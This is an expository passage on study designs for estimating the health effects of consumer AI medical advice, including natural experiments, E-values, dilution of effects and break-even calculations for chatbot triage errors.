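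Self-controlled designs compare each person with themselves at other times. Characteristics that stay the same during the study, such as education, long-standing illness and a lifelong tendency to worry, therefore do not bias the comparison, even if nobody measured them. These designs are especially useful for studying AI because many of the differences between users and non-users are hard to measure.

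The design makes confounding by indication worse, though, when it is used carelessly. Suppose a man's risk of going to hospital is 1 in 10,000 in an ordinary week and 1 in 100 in a week with new chest pain, and he asks a chatbot only when he has pain. Comparing his weeks with and without AI would make a chatbot that has no effect appear to multiply his risk by 100.

Comparing two episodes of similar pain in the same person, one in which they asked a chatbot and one in which they searched the web, would be much better than comparing users with non-users. The episodes could still differ in severity, though, and the person may have applied something learned in the first to the second. The design also excludes anyone who died in the first episode, so it can't measure the most serious harm.

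The E-value answers a different question, which is how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For the ratio of 1.95 in the first example, this gives

1.95 + √(1.95 × 0.95) ≈ 3.3.

A confounder that was 3.3 times as common among AI users, and that multiplied the risk of hospitalisation by 3.3, would be just strong enough to account for the whole association. A confounder can be weaker in one respect if it is stronger in the other. The symptom in the example is only 3 times as common among users, but it multiplies the risk by 10, so it could more than account for the association.

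An E-value of 3.3 would be fairly reassuring if the main worry were income or education, which rarely triple the risk of hospitalisation in a month. It offers little reassurance about new symptoms, because crushing chest pain, for example, can raise that risk far more than threefold. Even weaker confounding could explain some apparent benefits. For a ratio below 1, researchers calculate the E-value from its reciprocal, so a 20% reduction in risk (a ratio of 0.8, or 1.25 when inverted) has an E-value of only about 1.8.

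For KFF's MMR result, the ratio is 35 / 20 = 1.75 and the E-value is 2.9. Lacking a trusted doctor roughly doubles belief in the myth about COVID-19 deaths. If it has the same effect on belief in the MMR myth, lacking a trusted doctor would have to be about nine times as common among weekly AI users as among people who never use AI for health to explain the whole difference, so it can explain only part of it. The E-value covers only confounding. It would be just as high if people had believed the myth first and turned to AI afterwards, and it doesn't account for selective samples or errors in classifying people as users or non-users.

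### What studies of AI users have measured

No cohort or linked-record study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report whether people who use general-purpose AI for medical advice end up healthier or sicker than comparable people who don't. Parikh and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that researchers had not yet established long-term cohorts linking AI use to health outcomes. In September, *Patient use of AI chatbots* (2026) still listed the effect on health outcomes as a question for future research.

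Most of the literature does not compare users with non-users. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* covers 286 studies available by July 2025. Researchers rated chatbot responses in 64.3% of them and relied on people's own reports of their opinions or use in 44.4%. Only seven studies (2.4%) documented how people used chatbots without a researcher's direction.

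Without such studies, researchers can claim more than weaker designs support. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises the Portuguese symptom-checker study by Cotte and colleagues and rates its evidence as "Good". Xi also writes in the title that the self-assessment "led to" better decisions, which is too strong for a study with no control group.

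Comparing users with non-users also requires a large sample. Suppose 1% of people with new chest or abdominal pain suffer a complication of delayed treatment, and asking a chatbot instead of searching lowers that risk by a fifth. By the rule of thumb for trials, researchers would need about 39,600 people in each group, and more after weighting. The largest study with human participants in the review had 2,406 people. A health service or large insurer could reach the required size if its members agreed to share their chatbot and search histories. Otherwise, researchers can use designs based on outside events, which don't require measuring every difference between users and non-users.

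## Natural experiments with health websites, broadband and AI

A natural experiment is an event outside people's control that changes access to information for some of them, or from a certain date. If two women's internet speeds differ only because of where the telephone company built its exchange, comparing them avoids confounding by indication, even if nobody has recorded their symptoms. Researchers can also measure the health of everyone in an area, including people affected by someone else's question, such as the asker's baby or other patients in a waiting room.

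These advantages hold only if nothing else changes at the same place and time, and most events change people's use of information only slightly. Economists and doctors have applied such designs to health websites and broadband for more than a decade, so their studies are the best guide to what researchers could learn about AI from these designs.

### A Dutch website and visits to family doctors

In March 2012 the Dutch College of General Practitioners launched Thuisarts.nl, a free website that explains in plain language what to do about common complaints and when to contact a doctor. It became available to the whole country at once, which left no region without it to serve as a comparison. Researchers therefore compared the period after the launch with the trend before it, a design called an interrupted time series. In its simplest form the model is

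visits in month t = a + b × t + c × (months since launch) + seasonal pattern + chance,

where b is the old monthly trend and c is the change in that trend after the launch.

The researchers used records from 2009 to 2014 covering about 912,000 patients and 18.1 million visits, a term that here includes telephone consultations. The average was 290 visits per 1,000 patients a month. Before the launch the monthly rate was rising by 0.826 per 1,000 each month, and afterwards it fell by 0.794 each month, so c was −1.620. Two years after the launch, the gap between the actual rate and the old trend was

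24 × 1.620 ≈ 39 visits per 1,000 patients a month,

or about 12% of the visits that the old trend predicted. Across the Netherlands that would be some 675,000 fewer visits in March 2014 alone.

Something other than the site may have changed the trend. To check, the researchers looked at three complaints that the site did not cover or that hardly anyone read about there: head injury, premenstrual syndrome and contact eczema. Visits for these did not change (−0.001 per 1,000 a month, p = 0.96), while visits for the ten most-read topics fell.

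This support is weaker than it appears because the three complaints are uncommon. The published p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way. If the three complaints accounted for 2 visits per 1,000 patients a month, a 12% fall over two years would lower that rate by only 0.01 each month, far too little for this comparison to detect. The researchers also chose two of the three complaints after planning the study.

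The size of the effect is also hard to believe given the site's traffic, which reached 2.9 million page views a month at the end of 2014. Even at that later peak, 675,000 fewer visits would mean almost one avoided visit for every four pages viewed. Many of those readers had already seen a doctor, since 90% of Dutch family doctors used the site during consultations. The ten most-read topics also accounted for only about a tenth of the total fall (0.169 of 1.620), although the effect could have been spread over the site's 600 other topics.

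Rising patient charges are another possible cause, though the researchers thought them unlikely to explain a 12% fall. The amount that Dutch patients paid towards hospital care rose in steps over these years to €360. Visits to family doctors stayed free, but a visit can lead to a referral or a blood test that the patient has to pay for, so some people may have avoided going.

Thuisarts probably did reduce consultations, but by less than 12%. About two thirds of the fall was in telephone consultations, where a good web page can most easily replace a quick question. *Primary care randomised controlled trial of a tailored interactive website* tested a British site on coughs, colds and similar infections, and estimated that it cut consultations with family doctors by 25%, at least for a few months.

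Fewer doctor visits do not necessarily mean better health, and the Dutch researchers did not claim that they did. *Navigating chest pain online* reports that the Thuisarts pages on chest pain now get 533,000 views a year, and that coronary disease accounts for 1.5–10% of chest pain in primary care. If those pages kept 1,000 typical patients at home, coronary disease would be the cause of the pain in 15 to 100 of them. Good pages should mainly deter patients without coronary disease, but a count of doctor visits can't show whether they do.

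Thuisarts is most comparable to chatbots for everyday questions with a standard answer. It gives every reader the same text, written by doctors and based on the guidelines the reader's own doctor uses. A chatbot's answer varies with the user and the wording of the question, so a similar fall in visits after a chatbot's launch would be more worrying.

### English broadband and caesarean sections

A geographical discontinuity design compares people on either side of a line that changes their access to something but should not otherwise matter. *Mums Go Online* (Amaral-Garcia, Nardotto and colleagues, 2020) uses the boundaries between telephone exchange areas in England. Early broadband ran over copper wires and slowed with distance from the local exchange. Engineers had laid out the network for voice calls in the 1930s, and its boundaries were irregular, so one neighbourhood could be connected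 to a nearby exchange and the adjoining one to an exchange far away.

The researchers found 1,209 such pairs of neighbourhoods, each with about 600 households. The near neighbourhoods averaged 1.7 km from their exchange and the far ones 3.2 km. Nearly all the mothers in each pair (97.5%) gave birth in the same set of hospitals, so differences between doctors could hardly explain the results. In 2000, before broadband spread, caesarean rates in the near and far neighbourhoods were almost equal, at 20.9% and 21.1%. The researchers then compared how the rates changed once broadband began to spread rapidly in 2005, using records of more than 520,000 births up to 2011.

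| Outcome | Rate in 2000 | Effect of living near the exchange, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any caesarean, all mothers | 21.0% | +0.52 (+0.09 to +0.95) |
| Any caesarean, first-time mothers | 22.6% | +1.36 (+0.42 to +2.30) |
| Planned caesarean, all mothers | 9.7% | +0.38 (+0.09 to +0.67) |
| Emergency caesarean, all mothers | 13.8% | +0.17 (−0.22 to +0.56) |

Better broadband raised caesareans by 2.5% overall (0.52 / 21.0) and by 6% among first-time mothers. The 6% estimate covers all types of caesarean, although the paper's abstract describes it as a rise in elective (planned) ones. The estimate for planned caesareans among first-time mothers is 0.52 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

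The researchers argue that women read about caesareans online and asked for one, which is only possible if the operation is planned. But planned operations account for only about a third of the rise among first-time mothers. The rest would have to be emergency caesareans, which doctors decide on during labour. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true split could be quite different, so the evidence that broadband raised caesareans is stronger than the evidence about how.

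Amaral-Garcia and colleagues found no change in the health of mothers or babies, and estimated the extra cost at about £6.5 million a year. The health finding is less conclusive than it sounds, because only about 5 in every 1,000 mothers had a caesarean as a result of better broadband, and even a large effect on those mothers would barely change the average. The margin of error for stillbirths is about 1.4 per 1,000 births, compared with a national rate of around 5 per 1,000 at the time.

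The effect was largest among first-time mothers in poorer neighbourhoods, at 2.2 points compared with 0.6 in richer ones, although that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, poorer women got something from the internet that richer women already had, either useful knowledge or a preference for an operation they didn't need.

One way the result applies to chatbots is that it suggests information can change treatment even when doctors don't earn more by treating more, since English hospital staff were on fixed salaries. The Sichuan trial in *Directional AI Advice* found the same kind of shift in tests and prescriptions. But broadband delivers much more than health information, so a study of it measures the effect of everything people do online. Columbia Business School describes research by Donati, Sobbrio and others that linked the spread of broadband in Italy to hospital records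 from 2001 to 2013 and found more mental health diagnoses, particularly among people who got broadband young. Few of those cases can have come from reading medical advice.

### Broadband and vaccination in Italy and England

A difference-in-differences design compares the change in a group that an event affects strongly with the change in a group that it affects less:

effect = (after − before in the exposed group) − (after − before in the comparison group).

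Suppose vaccination falls from 92% to 88% in well-connected regions and from 92% to 91% in poorly connected ones. The estimated effect is −4 − (−1) = −3 percentage points. The two groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the event they would have changed by the same amount.

*Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news* (Carrieri, Madio and Principe, 2019) used a court ruling as a natural experiment. In March 2012 a court in Rimini awarded compensation to a family after wrongly accepting that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had caused their child's autism. Italian Google searches for vaccines and autism rose by 600%. If the internet spread the false claim, vaccination should have fallen further where more homes could get broadband.

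After the ruling, each additional 10 percentage points of broadband coverage was associated with a fall of 1.44 points in MMR vaccination. The researchers repeated the analysis 2,000 times with randomly chosen dates and levels of coverage, and the average effect was about zero.

The data cover only 21 regions, though. The ruling concerned only MMR, but vaccination against hepatitis B fell slightly more (by 1.55 points), and vaccination against polio and diphtheria fell nearly as much. Parents may have come to distrust all vaccines, or the better-connected regions may have been changing in some other way after 2012.

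*Information and Vaccine Hesitancy* (Amaral-Garcia, Nardotto and colleagues, 2024) found that broadband lowered MMR vaccination in England between 2000 and 2011. A rise in broadband take-up of one standard deviation, about 26 percentage points, reduced vaccination by around 20%. A simple comparison misleadingly suggests the opposite, because places with more broadband had higher vaccination but also differed in income and education. The researchers therefore used only the variation in broadband that they could predict from the previous year's rainfall, since wet weather makes a reliable connection more expensive to provide.

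The reversal is more informative than the 20% estimate. Broadband take-up grew by more than two standard deviations over the period, so the estimate would imply that vaccination ended up over 40% lower than it would otherwise have been. But vaccination rates rose in the second half of the decade, when broadband was spreading fastest. Rainfall may also affect families in ways unrelated to the internet.

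Giaccherini, Kopinska and their co-workers traced the effect of online content through to illness. They found that when anti-vaccine sentiment on Twitter rose by 10 percentage points in an Italian municipality, MMR coverage fell by 0.43 points. Hospitalisations rose by 2.1 per 100,000 residents among people the vaccination programme does not target, such as newborns, pregnant women and people with weak immune systems. These patients had not acted on the tweets themselves, so researchers could count them only by comparing whole municipalities.

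Evidence from broadband is probably least useful for predicting AI's effect on vaccination. The early web let false claims reach parents unchecked, while chatbots tend to repeat official guidance on vaccines, and the vaccine chatbot tested in the Chinese trial raised uptake. AI could well have the opposite effect to broadband. But as with broadband, a small change in advice, repeated across a population, should still harm or protect people who never saw it.

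### What a doctor in the family is worth

Websites and broadband give people information that they must apply to their own situation. A relative who is a doctor knows the patient and will answer questions at any hour, which is closer to what AI companies hope chatbots can offer. If having such a relative greatly improved health, good AI advice might do so too.

Families with doctors are healthier, but they are also richer and better educated. *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care of Their Parents?* (Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw, 2019) used a lottery to remove these differences. Dutch medical schools had more applicants than places, and until 1999 a weighted national draw decided who got in. The study followed the parents of about 22,000 people who first applied between 1988 and 1999. Winning the first draw raised an applicant's chance of becoming a doctor by only 36 percentage points,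 because many losers tried again. Dividing the difference in outcomes between winners' and losers' parents by 0.36 gives the effect of having a child who is a doctor.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely doctors' parents were to have died by the end of 2018. A minus sign means they were less likely.

| Comparison | Fathers | Mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Parents in the whole population | −6.6 | −4.3 |
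| Parents of college graduates | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Parents of lottery applicants | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Effect estimated from the lottery (95% confidence interval) | 0.0 (−2.9 to +2.9) | +0.7 (−1.6 to +2.9) |

The apparent benefit shrinks as the families compared become more alike, and it disappears in the lottery. Total healthcare costs did not clearly change either. Artmann and colleagues conclude that informal access to a doctor makes no important difference in the Netherlands. Their data firmly rule out the 6.6-point gap, but not a benefit of 2 points for fathers, which would be large given that about 17% of the fathers had died.

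A Swedish study by Yiqun Chen, Petra Persson and Maria Polyakova, published in 2022, reached the opposite conclusion. Artmann and colleagues, describing its 2019 version, report that it also used a medical school lottery, but with only 188 winners and 555 losers. Older relatives of the winners had fewer heart attacks and took preventive medicines more reliably, and younger relatives were more likely to get the HPV vaccine. To study longer periods, the researchers compared doctors' relatives with lawyers' relatives and found that mortality after 25 years was 2 percentage points lower among the doctors' relatives.

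Artmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with lawyers in their Dutch data and also found lower mortality among doctors' parents, although the Dutch lottery had shown no such effect. Lawyers' families are therefore probably not similar enough to doctors' families, and the Swedish mortality result from the same comparison deserves less weight than the Swedish lottery results. The lottery has a more credible design, but its results come from a small number of families.

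Access to expertise can also lead people away from standard advice. Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, checked whether 5.9 million Swedes followed 63 official guidelines on medicines. People with no doctor in the close family followed them 54.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for similar people who were doctors or had one in the close family. The gap was 8.4 percentage points for doctors themselves and 1.8 for relatives who were not doctors.

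The study compared similar people rather than using a natural experiment, so unmeasured differences may explain part of the gap. The result is still surprising because people with higher incomes usually follow guidelines more closely. The gap was widest for antibiotics, at 5.2 points. Under antibiotic guidelines, patients start with a narrower drug, partly to protect everyone else from resistant bacteria. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that expertise gives people the confidence to ignore rules that don't seem to serve them. A chatbot designed to support what the individual user wants could have the same effect on far more people and harm others as a result.

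These studies of doctors' relatives give a rough idea of how much good advice can achieve where everyone already has a doctor. If having a doctor in the family for years lowers deaths by at most a few percentage points, a chatbot is unlikely to do much better in the Netherlands or Sweden. Unlike a chatbot, a relative can examine the patient, phone a colleague and insist on a hospital visit, although people may ask a chatbot many questions they would never take to a relative. The maximum benefit may be much larger where the alternative is no care. The studies are of little use for estimating harm, because a doctor is less likely than a chatbot to give a parent dangerous advice.

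### Events that change access to AI

Companies, regulators and technical failures regularly change who can use a chatbot and what answers it gives. Researchers could use several kinds of these changes as natural experiments.

| Event | Comparison group | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| A health feature reaches some places or accounts first | Similar places or accounts that get it later | Companies choose where to start, and the keenest users sign up first |
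| A government blocks a chatbot, as Italy did in 2023 | Neighbouring countries, or Italian areas where few people used it | People switch to another chatbot or get around the block, and holidays differ between countries |
| An outage | The same hours in other weeks | People wait an hour and ask again |
| A company changes its safety rules | Users of a rival chatbot with unchanged rules | The change follows publicity about a death, which itself alters behaviour |
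| Free users get a better model | Paying users who already had it | The two groups differ, and other features change on the same day |
| A user reaches a usage limit | Users whose question came just before the limit | Heavy users may be more ill than others |

The best-known block is Italy's, where OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. The decision was unrelated to health, as a natural experiment requires, but ChatGPT was only four months old and the effect on doctor visits was probably too small to detect. If 2% of Italians would have asked it about their health that month, and its advice would have cut their visits to doctors by 10%, the block would have raised total visits by 0.2%. By comparison, Italy's public holiday on 25 April, which most of its neighbours don't share, closes surgeries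 on one working day in twenty and so lowers the month's visits by up to 5%. The same block today would affect many more users, but they would also have more chatbots to switch to.

Chatbot outages are frequent and sudden, but they can show only the effect of losing a chatbot for a few hours, not the effect of having one for years. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, so a six-hour outage could interrupt about 10 million of them. Hardly any will be worse off for asking later, except those with an emergency. The outcome to examine is therefore how soon people with strokes or heart attacks reach hospital during an outage.

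Usage limits allow the closest comparison between individuals. Two people on a free plan might both ask about a swollen leg, one with the last question the limit allows and the other with the first question over it, which the chatbot refuses or passes to a weaker model. If users don't know how many questions they have left, which side of the limit a question falls on is close to chance. This is a discontinuity design in which the boundary is a number of messages instead of a geographic border. It would fail if worried people saved their last question for the symptom that frightened them most, but researchers could check for that by comparing what people ask on either side of the limit. They would need the company's logs, linked, with permission, to medical records.

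Staged launches are probably the most useful for measuring effects on a whole population, because they last. When ChatGPT Health launched in stages in 2026, people who lacked it could still use ordinary ChatGPT, so a study of that launch would estimate what the health version adds, not what AI advice does overall. When a feature reaches many regions at different times, researchers should compare each region only with those that don't yet have it. If a region that got the feature in January serves as the comparison for one that got it in July, and the effect is still growing in the first region, the estimate can be far too small or even have the wrong sign.

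### How a real effect disappears in the total

Most of these events alter the behaviour of a small share of people, and the rest dilute the effect. Suppose a launch raises the share of people who use AI medical advice by 5 percentage points, and that using it cuts a person's visits to doctors by 10%. If those people normally make an average number of visits, total visits change by

0.05 × (−10%) = −0.5%.

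A 10% fall in visits among users would be a major finding, but it could appear as only a 0.5% fall in a region's weekly visits, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of a cold week or a school holiday.

The rule of thumb for the size of a trial can be adapted to show how hard. If weekly visits typically vary by s around their seasonal pattern, and d is the change to be detected, the number of weeks needed before and after the event is about

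16 × s² / d².

Detecting a change of 0.5% when the variation is 3% takes 16 × 9 / 0.25 = 576 weeks of data, or 11 years, on each side of the launch, and any chatbot will change in that time.

A good comparison region greatly reduces the number of weeks of data needed, because flu and holidays affect both regions. If the gap between the two regions varies by only 0.5% from week to week, 16 weeks on each side are enough. This assumes that one week's deviation doesn't carry over into the next. In an epidemic it would, so the real number will be higher. The calculation still shows why an interrupted time series with no comparison group is a poor choice for AI, even though it appeared to work for Thuisarts.

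Collecting data for more weeks doesn't remove bias. Researchers estimate the effect on users by dividing the total effect by the 5-percentage-point rise in use, which multiplies any error by 20. If a slightly milder flu season in the launch region lowers visits there by 0.5%, they will estimate that the chatbot cuts its users' visits by 10%, even if it has no effect.

Researchers can reduce the dilution by counting only the visits that AI is most likely to affect. Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, so a launch might raise use by 15 percentage points among people under 30, with an expected change of 1.5% in their visits. Calls to nurse lines about minor symptoms may change more than visits overall, as telephone consultations did in the Netherlands. Researchers should choose these groups before looking at the results, because if they test enough subgroups, one will probably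 show an effect by chance.

### Hospitals that let AI draft replies to patients

The largest AI study of this kind so far concerns a tool for clinicians, a language model that drafts their replies to patients' online messages. In *Fewer Visits, Longer Stays*, Wu, Bao and Sharda (2026) compared 267 US hospitals that adopted the model in 2023 with 747 that did not. Using a difference-in-differences analysis, they estimate that the model reduced hospital visits by 12.5% and lengthened the median stay by 12.2%. They argue that better messaging resolved simple problems remotely, so the patients who still came in were sicker.

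The two results fit that account, since losing only the shortest 12.5% of visits would raise the median stay without any patient staying longer. But longer stays could also have caused the fall in visits, because a hospital that is short of staff may take longer over each patient and so have room for fewer. The fall in visits and the rise in median stay nearly cancel out (0.875 × 1.122 ≈ 0.98), roughly as they would in a hospital that was already full.

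The dilution calculation also makes 12.5% hard to accept. The drafts can affect only patients who send messages. If one visit in five would normally follow a message, the drafts would have to prevent more than 60% of those visits (12.5 / 20). Yet the tool changes only the wording and perhaps the speed of a reply that a clinician would have sent anyway. More likely, much of the fall occurred because hospitals that adopted the model early were also expanding video appointments or moving minor care to clinics. Wu and colleagues obtained similar results with an instrumental variable, but that supports the estimate only if whatever predicted adoption was otherwise unrelated to visits.

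Even if the whole 12.5% were real, it would be weak evidence about consumer AI medical advice, because a clinician is responsible for each reply and can see the patient's records. The study measures hospital use, so it also can't show whether the patients who stayed away were right to.

### The missing study

As of early December 2026, no completed natural experiment on consumer AI medical advice appears to have measured either care use or health. *Directional AI Advice* comes closest on care use, but it used a lottery to create the difference in access. Economists have used natural variation to study how ChatGPT changes the websites people visit at home, drawing on the fact that households whose earlier browsing involved tasks ChatGPT does well were more likely to adopt it later. Someone who starts using a chatbot for spreadsheets can then also ask it about a child's rash, so the same approach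 could be applied to health if researchers could link browsing data to medical records. It would fail if people who work with spreadsheets were already becoming healthier than other people for other reasons.

A company could make a much better study possible with little extra effort, because it has to release most new features gradually anyway to check that they work. It could randomly choose which regions get a health feature first and publish the dates in advance. Health services and insurers could then use their own records to compare visits, late diagnoses and deaths across regions, without seeing any conversations. The company would also need to publish how many people in each region used the feature. Otherwise, a result near zero could mean either that the advice had no effect or that hardly anyone had asked for it.

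## Combining the evidence into a net estimate

Since no cohort study or natural experiment has measured the net effect directly, researchers have to build an estimate from parts. For each type of question, they multiply the number of times people ask it by the share who change what they do because of the answer, and by the health that each change gains or loses:

net effect in QALYs = Σₖ Nₖ × (aₖ × Gₖ − bₖ × Lₖ).

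Here Nₖ is the number of questions of type k. Because of the answers, a share aₖ of askers do something better for their health, which gains Gₖ QALYs on average, and a share bₖ do something worse, which loses Lₖ QALYs on average. Both G and L include effects on other people, such as the baby whose mother asked about a fever. Answers that don't change what people do drop out of the sum, whether right or wrong.

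Researchers need to separate questions by type because even a common type can have little effect on health. For example, OpenAI reports that nearly 2 million ChatGPT messages a week concern health insurance, but few of those can directly change anyone's health.

### A precedent from Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand multiplied exposure by effect in this way in a 2024 *Science* paper on COVID-19 vaccines. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method. In randomised experiments, thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. The researchers used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook in early 2021, then combined each prediction with the number of users who had seen the link.

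Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view than unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. According to CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while the unflagged stories, many of them from mainstream newspapers, lowered intentions by 2.28 points. The chatbot in *Directional AI Advice* attached a caution to 69.7% of its mentions of ordinary medicines. Repeated across millions of conversations, such cautions could likewise affect health more than a rare dangerous answer.

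Critics have questioned whether people's responses to headlines in an experiment predict their behaviour in real life. A fall of 2.28 points in vaccination intentions among 233 million users is about 5.3 million people. MIT Sloan reports an exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without this content. Together, these figures imply that more than half of the lost intentions became lost vaccinations, but the experiments measured only intentions.

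Even the effect on intentions is uncertain. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* reports three experiments in which false headlines about vaccines did not lower people's intention to get vaccinated, perhaps because most participants had already made up their minds. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that the average effect on intentions is small. This method is designed to add up small effects, but if the true effect per view is half the estimate, the true total is also half the estimated total.

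*Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) points out that misleading content often reaches people who already believe it, so many of the views may change nothing. Weighting by views also assumes that a person's tenth discouraging headline has as much effect as the first, and the average user saw nearly 12 vaccine links. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) instead linked exposure to antivaccine tweets in US counties to vaccination rates and cases. This avoids extrapolating from headlines, but counties that see more of these tweets may also differ in other ways.

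Allen and her co-authors at least had Facebook's own view counts and randomised estimates for the same kind of content, but nobody outside the AI companies has comparable data for chatbots.

### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions of each type | Company logs, surveys | Companies publish few breakdowns, and people forget what they asked |
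| Share of questions that are emergencies | Doctors' review of shared conversations | Many conversations leave out the details doctors need |
| Share who would seek care anyway | Plans recorded before the answer appears | People often don't do what they plan |
| Shares prompted and deterred | Randomised trials | Trials have rarely included people still deciding whether to seek care |
| Health gained or lost | Clinical studies of delayed treatment | Patients who arrive late differ from those who arrive early |

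The number of uses is the best-measured input, but researchers need to count the uses that could affect a decision. Hua and colleagues cite a KFF finding that 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. The other 59% may still have asked about symptoms, but fewer of them were making a decision that the answer could change.

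Error rates are a poor substitute for the shares of users prompted to seek care and deterred from seeking it, and they also vary widely. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, found that symptom checkers' accuracy in advising where to seek care ranged from 11.5% to about 90%.

The health consequence is often the hardest input to measure. The sickest patients tend to reach hospital first, so simply comparing early and late arrivals can make early treatment look useless or even harmful.

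### A break-even example

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose 1 million people each ask a chatbot one question about symptoms, and 2% of them (20,000) have an emergency. Without AI, 80% of those people (16,000) would seek care in time and 4,000 would not. The chatbot deters 3% of the 16,000 (480 people) from seeking care in time and prompts 20% of the 4,000 (800 people) to do so. On balance, 320 more people get timely care.

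To find the point at which gains and losses cancel, let E be the number of emergencies, g the share who would go anyway, p the share of the others whom the chatbot prompts, and d the share of the first group whom it deters. The chatbot prompts E × (1 − g) × p people and deters E × g × d. These are equal when

d = p × (1 − g) / g.

With g at 80% and p at 20%, the break-even deterrence rate is 0.20 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 5%. The assumed rate of 3% is below that, so the chatbot helps.

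The next table shows how the break-even rate changes with g and p. The last column keeps deterrence at 3% and prompting at 20%.

| Would go anyway (g) | Break-even if AI prompts 10% | If it prompts 20% | If it prompts 30% | Change in people getting timely care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% | +1,240 |
| 70% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 12.9% | +780 |
| 80% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | +320 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% | −140 |
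| 95% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.6% | −370 |

The net effect changes from benefit to harm when g rises above about 87%. At that point, so many more users would have gone than stayed at home that the chatbot does net harm even though it is almost seven times as likely to prompt someone who would have stayed at home as to deter someone who would have gone.

The same algebra gives a rough standard for judging test results. Suppose the chatbot under-triages a share u of emergencies, and a share f of people change their plans when its advice conflicts with them. Then d = u × f and p = (1 − u) × f. Substituting these into the break-even formula cancels f and leaves

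u = 1 − g.

If 80% of people with an emergency would seek emergency care anyway, a chatbot helps if it under-triages fewer than 20% of emergencies and does harm if it under-triages more. Whether a chatbot meets this standard can depend on the test format, since the models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested under-triaged 17% of emergencies in one format and 50% in another.

The standard assumes that both groups get equally good advice and are equally willing to follow it. If people who already plan to get emergency care are harder to sway, as callers to the Australian nurse line seemed to be, a chatbot could under-triage somewhat more than 20% of emergencies and still break even.

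### Over-triage and unequal severity

So far the example ignores the other 980,000 questions. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) notes that debates about health chatbots often overlook the physical and mental harm false alarms do to patients. If the chatbot causes 49,000 more needless visits than it prevents, and the patient loses 0.0005 QALYs (about four hours of full health) from each, the total loss is 24.5 QALYs. If timely care in an emergency is worth 0.2 QALYs on average, the 320 extra people gain 64 QALYs, so the net gain falls to about 40. The break-even deterrence rate drops from 5% to 4.2%.

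The advice could improve health and still not be worth its financial cost. At $200 each, the needless visits would cost $9.8 million. A health service willing to pay $100,000 per QALY could buy 98 QALYs with that money, more than the 64 gained.

Differences in severity can reverse the result even if the numbers of people prompted and deterred stay the same. If the 800 people prompted gain 0.15 QALYs each and the 480 deterred lose 0.3 each, the gains total 120 QALYs and the losses 144. The chatbot then causes a net loss of 24 QALYs, before counting needless visits, even though it increases the number of people who get care in time.

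Either group could have more at stake. People who would seek care anyway probably have more alarming symptoms on average, and so more to lose. But chatbots seem to rarely miss textbook emergencies, so the people they deter may have illnesses that look less serious. Doctors would have to review cases from both groups to find out.

### Using studies with opposite biases

Researchers shouldn't simply average the available studies to estimate an input such as d, because a large biased study would outweigh a small sound one, and ten studies with the same bias provide little more evidence than one. They should first judge which way each study is likely to err. If a study that is biased towards finding harm still finds a benefit, the benefit is probably real, and possibly larger than estimated. If one study is biased towards harm and another towards benefit, and both measure the same estimand, the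 truth probably lies between their results.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the size of a bias. Suppose AI users are 1.3 times as likely as similar non-users to have a serious complication, and researchers believe that unrecorded symptoms inflate this ratio by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. Dividing 1.3 by these factors gives a corrected ratio of 0.81 to 1.08. The estimated effect is then between a 19% reduction in risk and an 8% increase, rather than the original 30% increase, and this range does not yet allow for chance.

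Vignette tests overestimate deterrence if one counts every under-triaged answer as a deterred patient, because many people ignore the advice. The Portuguese symptom-checker study probably underestimates it, because it mostly missed people who stayed at home. Its published numbers give a rough value for d. Doctors judged that 41 people who planned and made an emergency visit were right to go, and that two of the people who switched from emergency care to something less urgent had needed emergency care. So of the 43 people who planned an emergency visit and needed one, two were deterred, or 4.7% (95% confidence interval about 0.6% to 16%).

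This is close to the break-even rate in the example, and the interval extends well above and below that rate, even before allowing for the study's other weaknesses.

Its other numbers are more favourable. Another 54 people who had not planned an emergency visit made one that doctors judged appropriate, so fewer than half of the people known to have needed emergency care had intended to get it. This suggests g could be well below 80%, although many of the 54 would probably have gone anyway as they got worse.

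### Simulation and the value of information

A single total is misleading when the inputs are this uncertain. Researchers can assign probabilities to a range of values for each input, draw one value for each at random, calculate the total, and repeat this thousands of times. Health economists call this probabilistic sensitivity analysis.

Where data are missing, analysts can ask experts to estimate the ranges. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) did this for political persuasion, asking 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's 16-point effect in a survey experiment would remain a day after people saw it as a real advert.

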